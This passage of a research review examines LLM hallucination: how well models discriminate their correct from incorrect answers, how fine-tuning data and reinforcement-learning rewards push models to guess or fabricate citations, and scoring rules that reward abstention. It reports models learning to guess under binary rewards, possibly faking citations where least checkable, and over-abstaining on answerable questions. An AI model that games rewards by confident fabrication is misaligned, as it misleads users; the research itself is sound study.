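With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss falls to about 28% of correct answers. It becomes negligible, at less than 5%, only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95. Yona and colleagues say no method has reached that level on questions that depend heavily on knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues got 0.87 on trivia, which is slightly above the range Yona and colleagues give but still well below 0.95.

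Newer measurements agree with the range. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 5,000 trivia questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, and confidence removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. On a set of real search queries, it removed only 9% to 16%.

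Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four models, had the weakest confidence signal. Models with more informative signals gained more accuracy from abstaining when confidence was low, but a model's overall accuracy did not predict this gain. Knowing more facts and recognizing which answers are likely to be right therefore seem to be separate abilities, though four models are too few to establish this. The base version of Llama 3 discriminated slightly better than the chat version (0.85 against 0.83), so post-training can damage calibration, as it did for GPT-4, without much harm to discrimination.

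These figures depend on correct marking. An earlier version of the study used an automatic marker that missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mostly because they appeared inside longer sentences. After this was corrected, that model fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was.

Yona and colleagues also point to probes that fail on new kinds of questions, and to models that give the same wrong answer with high confidence. They note that one attempt to train models to confess their faults worked for deliberate rule-breaking but not for hallucinations. They conclude that a model cannot learn to report errors that its internal states do not distinguish from its correct answers.

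Nobody has proved that models cannot get better at telling their correct answers from their errors. The information may already be in the model, and researchers may need better probes to extract it. The large gains that Kadavath and colleagues got from training on more tasks give this view some support. Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile, but doubt that one internal marker of truth covers every rare fact.

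Their own remedy is for models to express doubt instead of abstaining. In the example above, the model with the poor signal could answer all 100 questions and add a warning to the 60 on which its confidence is medium or low. It would keep all 60 correct answers and give only 8 of its 40 wrong answers without a warning. This requires the model's wording to match its internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues define as how rarely its answers contradict each other when it is asked the same question repeatedly. On their measure of this match, a score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to confidence, and leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

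When a model can't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, hedging still leaves users with a problem. Of the 60 answers with a warning, 28 would be right and 32 wrong, and users would have to check them all. But they could still use the 28 right answers, which abstention would have withheld.

### Invented, recent and obscure subjects

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models in August 2026 on questions the models should mostly be unable to answer. They wrote 750 questions on each of four subjects: invented people, places and works; events after a model's training; very obscure facts; and values blacked out in documents the model could read. The models could not search the web or reason at length before answering.

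Claude 4.5 Haiku stated a falsehood without any hedge in 11% of its responses, the lowest rate, and GPT-4o mini did so in 65%, the highest. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, did so in 63%. Models differed most on invented subjects, where they ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 on a combined score from 0 to 1 that rewards restraint, avoiding unhedged falsehoods, and calibration.

These rates reflect how readily each model abstains more than how well it can tell what it knows from what it does not. A model that abstained on every question would never state a falsehood, and three of the four kinds of question have no matching set of answerable questions on which such a model would do badly. The questions about obscure facts come closest to providing that check, because the models answered 24% of them correctly and without hedging. The models may therefore have abstained on some of the others when they could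 have answered correctly.

For documents, Şenol and colleagues did run the matching test by restoring the missing value. The models declined to answer 96.6% of the questions when the value was missing and answered 99.2% correctly when it was present. Models can thus tell almost perfectly whether a document in front of them contains the answer, but they have difficulty judging what they learned in training. Across models, scores on invented, recent and obscure subjects rose and fell together but showed no clear relation to scores on documents, so a developer cannot use one ability to predict the other.

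The exact percentages are uncertain because automatic rules sorted the responses. In a sample of 560 responses that two people also labelled, the rules understated the rate of abstaining or hedging by about 14 percentage points. The same four Claude models ranked highest under both the automatic and the human labels.

The models' stated confidence was also unreliable when they abstained. They were instructed to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no answer, but depending on the model, they did so in only 7% to 80% of abstentions. Some reported 95% or more, apparently as their confidence that abstaining was correct. A system that relies on these numbers would treat such an abstention as a confident answer.

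### How many errors the signal could prevent

If incentives were perfect, a model would always use the best criterion for its purpose. The table estimates the share of its errors that such a model could avoid, depending on its discrimination and on how many correct answers it would be acceptable to lose. The calculation assumes that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. This assumption only roughly fits the models that Cacioli tested.

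| AUROC | Errors avoided if 10% of correct answers are lost | If 25% are lost | If 50% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.79 (semantic entropy) | 44% | 68% | 87% |
| 0.85 | 57% | 79% | 93% |

With current uncertainty signals, a model could avoid between half and four-fifths of its factual errors by giving up a quarter of its correct answers. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA fit this estimate. By default, it made 73% fewer errors and gave 27% fewer correct answers than when it was instructed to guess. This large improvement required no new facts, but more than half of the answers it still gave were wrong.

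Changing incentives could therefore reduce hallucination much more than critics of the incentive explanation accept, but it could not eliminate hallucination without unacceptable drawbacks. Further reductions would require either a model that is better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones, which training might achieve, or a model with more knowledge.

The estimate is an average over many kinds of error, and the signal is weakest for falsehoods that the training text repeats. A model that has often read that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck may say so in all ten of its answers, which would make semantic entropy zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect consistent errors learned from training data. Similarly, *Layer of Truth* found that false text barely made models more hesitant.

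Even here a model may have some relevant knowledge. When Kadavath and colleagues presented the *TruthfulQA* questions as multiple choice, their large models were well calibrated, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Seeing the true answer among the options seems to help a model assign it an appropriate probability. But users who believe a myth rarely include the correct answer in their question, so correcting the training text or giving the model a reliable outside source is likely to reduce these errors more than penalizing guesses would.

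## Does post-training teach models to guess?

Even before post-training, a base model invents facts, but it also has a rough internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Post-training could teach it to abstain when that signal suggests an error. Many chatbots answer anyway, and researchers explain this in two ways. According to the data account, models learn to guess from example answers that go beyond what they learned in pretraining. According to the reward account, they learn to guess because reinforcement learning rewards answers that are right, or that look right to a rater, but doesn't reward abstaining.

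Guessing learned from the examples should appear after supervised fine-tuning and depend on which facts the examples contain, while guessing learned from the rewards should grow during the later stages and depend on what earns a reward.

### Correct answers that the model did not know

John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT, gave the best-known statement of the data account in a UC Berkeley lecture on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reported his example, a fine-tuning question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, to which the right answer is "Solo". If the model learned this in pretraining, the example teaches it to retrieve what it knows; otherwise, the example teaches it to produce a film title without knowing the right one.

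The example is true whether or not the model being trained has learned the title, so a fact-checker would pass it. But the same answer can be a good example for a large model and a bad one for a small model that never learned the title. The people who write and check examples usually cannot tell what the model has learned, and Schulman said the problem remains when another model writes the examples.

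A 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made a more general version of the argument. If a model imitates a person who can see something the model cannot, it will guess the missing information and then act as confidently as the person did. Developers could in theory prevent this by giving the model everything the person knew, but the post calls that very impractical.

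Schulman used the argument to support reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the reward can depend on whether they are right, so nobody has to know in advance what the model has learned. Anyone who blames rewards for hallucination therefore has to show that the rewards developers actually use encourage guessing.

### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the data account on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. To find out which facts were new to the model, they first asked each question, such as where Paris is located, using ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected 17 answers per prompt. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. Another 24% were highly known, meaning the model's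 most probable answer was right with every prompt.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on questions that none of the sets contained. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The table compares the model at its best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, with the model after 50 passes, by which time it had memorised every example.

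| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy on all questions, stopped early | Accuracy on all questions, 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known questions, stopped early | Accuracy on highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Known with some prompts only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

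After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that the base model had got right with every prompt. Across sets with different shares of unknown facts, accuracy in per cent closely followed a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of a set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 41%, and one that has learned both halves about 36%. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of facts that no fine-tuning set covered, but less steeply (a coefficient of −3.0).

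Unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them, so a developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping early or removing those examples. But accuracy is an indirect measure of guessing, and the fine-tuned models never had the option to abstain. The largest losses were on facts the base model knew. Gekhman and colleagues had shown that learning new facts damages a model's recall of old ones, which is slightly different from Schulman's claim that it teaches the model to guess.

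In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this damage. They first reproduced it in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

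If the damage came from a habit of asserting things without knowing them, any new facts should cause it. The researchers tested this by teaching the models invented facts about subjects with realistic names, such as Bergadena, an imaginary city, and subjects with random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. The more facts the models learned about subjects with realistic names, the more they forgot. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about subjects with random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them.

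New facts thus seem to interfere mainly with similar old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study that also suggests this, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

This is good evidence against Schulman's argument as an explanation of forgetting. It doesn't settle his main claim, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. A model could forget nothing and still become more likely to make up a birthday it never knew. It might also learn to answer questions about odd-looking identifiers without doing the same for ordinary names.

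Their most effective remedy changed the training objective and kept the same examples. It penalized the model for moving away from the predictions it made early in fine-tuning, before it had learned any new facts. The model then learned nearly all of the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones instead of 15. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, the same penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. So even when new facts in the data cause errors, developers can reduce those errors without editing the data.

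### Learning what to say when a fact is missing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested something closer to Schulman's claim. They reason that when a model is trained on examples it has no knowledge about, it cannot easily learn each answer, but it can reduce its training loss by learning what such answers usually look like. This produces a "blind guess", which the model then gives whenever a question is unfamiliar.

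Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on datasets that differed only in the answers attached to unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice dataset, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across A to D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C.

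For trivia questions, they compared three sets of example answers:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it abstained more as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random, it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

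The last two sets contained equal numbers of abstentions, so their placement made the difference. This directly supports Schulman's argument. Training on correct answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge taught it to answer such questions, and its answers were mostly wrong.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect in longer answers from a newer model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. They split each reply in a set of volunteer-written conversations into separate claims. They then asked the base model five questions about each claim, twice each, and counted the claim as known if the model recalled it consistently. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known.

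The most controlled part of the study compared three versions of the model, each trained on the same prompts with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 abstentions. Only the share of known claims in the ordinary answers was meant to differ. Each version then wrote biographies of 500 people, and the claims were checked against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in the training answers | Abstentions, out of 500 | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Share of claims supported |
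|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained 302 abstentions, but only the set without unknown claims produced a model that often abstained. Abstention examples apparently lose most of their effect when the training set also includes claims unknown to the model. The set in which half the claims were unknown did about as much harm as the set in which all were, which suggests that removing only some unknown claims would achieve little.

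The 100% version made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with 6,500 for the 50% version, but it also made 37% fewer supported ones. The gain was smaller on a second test with a wider range of subjects, where 84.7% of its claims had support, compared with 78.7% for the 50% version. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the training answers with more known claims were also somewhat longer.

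Another test by Becker and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from a general reluctance to answer. Half the questions were answerable, and half contained an invented word that made an answer impossible. A model trained on the original replies abstained on 51% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 79% after the unknown claims were removed from the training replies. But the published precision figures imply that abstention on the answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%. The share of all questions handled correctly rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%. In signal detection terms, the better-matched examples made the model much more inclined to abstain (a shift in criterion) but only slightly better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones (discrimination).

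The data explanation also involves an incentive. When an example answer is "Solo", next-word training rewards a model only for producing "Solo" and treats an admission of ignorance as a failure to imitate the example. Changing the examples works because it changes which responses the training objective favours.

### What rewards for correct answers change

Much of the reward account's popularity comes from a 2023 comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was less than one percentage point before post-training and about seven points after.

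*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this report on GPT-4 as evidence that both instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, even when they improve accuracy. GPT-4 had gone through both, so the comparison can't show which one hurt calibration. The 2026 paper also attributes part of the problem to the conversational format. It cites an experiment in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it came from a user. A model could learn that bias from example dialogues without any reward.

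However, rewarding correct answers can by itself destroy this kind of calibration. Suppose the evidence gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. A calibrated model that picks each option in proportion to these chances is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always picks A is right 60% of the time and gets more reward, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100% even though the evidence has not changed. The model's probabilities then no longer reflect its uncertainty, but it doesn't make more errors and may still be able to tell strong answers from weak ones. GPT-4's calibration chart is therefore weak evidence about hallucination.

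Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Each problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then gave the models questions with no answer, including mathematics problems from which another model had removed a necessary fact.

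All four models abstained less after this training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the abstention rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model fell from 30% to 8%, and the largest drops in the study exceeded 80%. Abstention rates were low even before the training, so these models were already mostly guessing.

Under this binary reward, each lucky guess strengthened the models' tendency to answer. Every training problem had a solution, so abstaining was never the correct response.

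Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on them. The table gives the resulting abstention rates.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems, standard training | Unanswerable word problems, 10% replaced | Unanswerable factual questions, standard training | Unanswerable factual questions, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
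| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by no more than five points, and by up to ten on one small test. The effect carried over to factual questions, but all of the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from this result that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

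The remedy also adds both a new kind of problem to the data and a way to earn a reward by abstaining. Shi and colleagues did not reward abstentions on the original problems, so the improvement supports both the data quality account and the incentive account.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the training method. The researchers trained copies of one Qwen2.5 chat model on the same mixture of mathematics problems in three ways: by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, by reinforcement learning with a binary reward, and by distillation, in which the stronger model gives token-by-token guidance on the Qwen model's own attempts.

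Of the four versions of the model, the one trained with reinforcement learning gave the worst signal, before it began to reason, of whether it would solve a problem. Its average AUROC was 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after imitation and 0.64 after distillation. A value below 0.5 means the model was generally more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve. But this measure uses only the probabilities of the first token, and may partly reflect how the model has learned to open its solutions.

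The ranking reversed once the models had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model attempt a problem many times, then took a vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence. Voting among only these attempts, rather than all of them, raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% after reinforcement learning but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% after imitation. The same reward that had made confidence misleading earlier made it more useful after reasoning. This kind of training might therefore help a model that decides whether to abstain after working through a problem, although the study did not let models abstain and covered only mathematics.

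*KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, cites two 2025 studies for the general claim that reinforcement learning with automatic checks makes models more confident and less likely to abstain. OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage, does not fit that claim. Becker and colleagues asked those versions for the same 500 biographies:

| Stage of OLMo 3 | Abstentions, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
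|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

OLMo 3 made less than half as many unsupported claims after the last stage as after the first, and slightly more supported ones. On the wider range of subjects, the later stages made little difference to the share of supported claims. The table rules out the idea that rewards always make a model guess more, but it doesn't show why OLMo 3 made fewer unsupported claims, because the stages differed in both data and objective.

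### Invented citations at each stage

Naboulsi followed one kind of hallucination through the same stages, in the largest experiment on the question so far. The study was pre-registered: its predictions and analysis were public before any model had answered a question. The 900 questions were of three kinds, with 300 of each:

- questions for which well-known sources exist
- questions for which a real source exists, but one that few other works cite
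- questions about invented work, for which any citation must be false

The models came from three open families, two from Tülu 3 at different sizes and one from OLMo 2. Each family included a base model and versions from three stages of post-training. All 12 models answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers.

On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Most of the increase came early. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high both after preference training and in the final versions.

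That timing favours the data account. Becker and colleagues' results add some support, because when they fine-tuned Qwen 3 on the Tülu 3 example answers, it abstained on only one of the 500 biographies. But example answers can carry the effects of rewards, because if a chatbot that has already been through preference training writes them, the new model learns to imitate its confident style.

Base models are also a poor baseline for judging honesty, since they rarely cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% of the final version's. An answer without citations cannot contain a false one, so part of the rise in false citations comes from models learning to cite at all.

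Changing the prompt avoids some of these difficulties because the model stays the same. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Versions | No request for sources | Request for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by the 47.8 points that Naboulsi reports. Longer answers leave more room for citations, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. For the post-trained versions, fabrication was about 28 points lower under that prompt than under the request for citations, so length explains only part of the effect.

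With three more models, the difference across 15 versions was 41.5 points, but one of the new base models, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi does not know why. A developer's "base" label evidently does not guarantee that a model behaves like other base models.

Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be steepest on questions about obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it. The prediction failed. Across 12 versions, the rise was about as steep for obscure sources as for well-known ones, and across 15 it was, if anything, slightly less steep. The second result is more informative because the larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, compared with 73% for the smaller one.

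This result is evidence against the idea that a model strategically fakes citations where it is least likely to be caught. It is weaker evidence against the reward account in general, because a rater who never looks up sources would reward fake ones equally on every kind of question, which would also produce a broad rise.

Naboulsi's scoring model seems to have judged answers largely by their number of citations. Its preference for post-trained answers fell from 86% to 52%, close to chance, when Naboulsi compared only answers with equal numbers of citations.

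Instruction-following remains a rival explanation, since a model that cannot look anything up can supply two citations on an obscure subject only by inventing them. The models complied readily when a prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the share of all answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

The models may also contain information they don't use. In one of the smaller models, a probe trained on citations separated real from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems specific to citations.

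The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between them. Another language model classified most of the citations, and about four in five of those it labelled fabricated were fabricated. Its labelling standards also shifted partway through the work, but the shift did not detectably favour any stage of training. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels used as a check.

### Changing only the reward

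None of the comparisons between stages can separate the effects of rewards and examples, because developers change the data, the objective and the amount of training at the same time. To isolate the effect of rewards, an experiment has to keep the starting model, the questions and the amount of training the same.

Kang and colleagues ran a small version of it on trivia and multiple-choice questions. Both of their reward schemes paid +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One gave −3 for abstaining, and the other gave 0. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average

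2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

One model was trained with a scheme that gives 2 points for a correct answer and takes away 3 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Answering is then better than abstaining whenever the probability of being correct is above zero. This is equivalent to binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with each score multiplied by 5 and reduced by 3. Another model was trained with the same scores except that abstaining earned 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being correct was above 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more often and the second abstained more often.

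*Honesty Is a Race* found that rewards had a similarly strong effect on abstention in mathematics. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the reward for abstention directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, across several models and datasets. Rewards can therefore create guessing or suppress it. However, these experiments used short answers that a program can check, while developers often train longer answers with a reward model, which has to estimate quality. The results therefore do not show how much of the guessing in ordinary chatbots comes from rewards.

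Reward models have a problem similar to the one Schulman described. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, using data in which the unfamiliar examples were all correct. These models then tended to rate new answers on unfamiliar subjects as correct, whether or not they were. A language model trained on such ratings would be rewarded for inventing things because of a flaw in the reward model's data.

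The missing experiment would vary both suspected causes, the training data and the reward. Researchers would fine-tune two versions of one base model, one on example answers it can already recall and one on answers that go beyond its knowledge, with the same number of abstentions in each set. They would then train copies of each version under four different rewards, using the same questions and number of steps: binary grading, grading with a penalty for errors, scores from a preference model without fact-checking, and a control that rewards only formatting. The control is necessary because any further training might change how often a model abstains. The answers used in this stage can't be held fixed, because in reinforcement learning the model generates them itself, and they will diverge as the rewards take effect.

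The test would ask for facts and citations on unfamiliar subjects. It would also include similar questions that the base model can answer, to catch models that decline to answer too often. If the example answers matter most, the two versions should still differ after identical rewards. If the rewards matter most, that difference should fade, and the models trained with binary grading or unchecked preferences should guess more than the control. A rise in fake citations only in the models trained on unchecked preferences would be the causal evidence that Naboulsi's study lacks.

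Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, for each of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. At that rate, the reinforcement learning for all eight combinations would take about 1,200 hours on the same chip.

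## Scoring rules that make honesty the best policy

Rewards can encourage or discourage guessing, so a developer needs to work out which behaviour earns the highest score before training or ranking a model. One way to reward honesty is to deduct points for errors, so that answering raises the expected score only above a certain confidence. Another is to ask the model for its confidence and score the number it gives.

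### What an error should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is better than abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the correctness threshold, t. To set a particular threshold, a developer solves for the penalty, which gives L = t/(1 − t). The average score for answering then becomes

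(p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive when p is above t and negative when it is below. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, use this result to let a user demand that at least a share t of a model's answers be right. If the model's confidence is accurate and it answers only above t, it will meet the target, and usually exceed it, because t is the lowest confidence at which it answers rather than the average.

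| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0 is binary grading, where answering is worthwhile if there is any chance of being right. The OpenAI preprint proposes the other three thresholds but misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 points, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.

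A penalty of one point per wrong answer changes the result for Cautious, the hypothetical model that answers 45 questions correctly and 15 wrongly and abstains on 40. It scores 30 points if it abstains on those 40 and −2 if it guesses. Even penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, which correspond to thresholds of only 5% and 9%, put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini on OpenAI's 2025 figures.

Exam boards have long used such penalties. The OpenAI preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. For example, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question sets the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. A candidate then gains nothing on average by guessing blindly, but does gain by guessing after ruling out one wrong option.

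In computing, the idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who published an optimal rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. In the usual version of Chow's rule, the penalty is 0 for a correct decision, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The system should classify an input only when its chance of being wrong is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should classify only if it is more than 80% sure.

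Declining to answer is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is low enough. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, puts the limit at 0.5 when a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, because that is the average penalty for a random guess between two classes. The limit is far higher for birthdays, since a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. A test could therefore give very little credit for "I don't know" and still discourage a model from inventing dates it knows nothing about.

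Kalai and colleagues prefer a version in which a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, because its incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with penalties, so the best behaviour is the same in both.

### Stating the penalty in the question

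No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, test questions that include the rules for scoring errors and abstentions.

How cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for wrong answers. When a test doesn't state that penalty, no model can do best under every possible one unless it is always right. Stating the penalty in the question makes this possible in principle, because a model can then answer whenever its confidence is above the threshold that penalty implies. The OpenAI preprint calls this behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at several thresholds, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

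In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They put the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

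| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

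The check lowers scores under only one of the four rules, ordinary accuracy. The check also helped at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points.

With a penalty of somewhat more than half a point per error, the check would have raised all four models' scores, even if the models had not been told about the penalty. When the rule is not stated, a model's error rate is its accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty. By this calculation, the check cut errors from about 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini, 44% to 14% for GPT-5, 47% to 15% for Grok and 30% to 20% for Claude. Gemini lost the most correct answers relative to the errors it avoided, about one for every two.

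Stating the rule also lets models adapt to it. Without the check, Grok's score with a one-point penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. When the question asked for a best guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% and its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4, while the accuracy of the other three models hardly moved. Claude had evidently been abstaining on questions it could sometimes answer, so the usual accuracy score understated what it knew.

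When the stated rule doesn't penalise errors, abstaining can't help, so the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains under this rule therefore come from the second attempt. They show that a developer could turn abstention off for tests that don't penalise errors, not that the same technique improves scores under every rule.

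Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four models. The check also takes a lot of compute, because each question requires two answers and a comparison.

### Scoring a stated probability

If a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, a user can tell only whether its confidence is above or below that threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes, a system with a threshold of 80% behaves the same way at 88% confidence as at 96%. A user who knew the model's exact confidence could decide what to do with the answer, but a model will state its confidence honestly only if doing so earns the best score.

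Some obvious scoring rules reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer, and its penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model honestly states 70%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it claims to be certain, its average penalty falls to 0.3.

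Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. A model that states confidence q receives a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

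The proof that this is proper takes a few lines. If the true probability of being right is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

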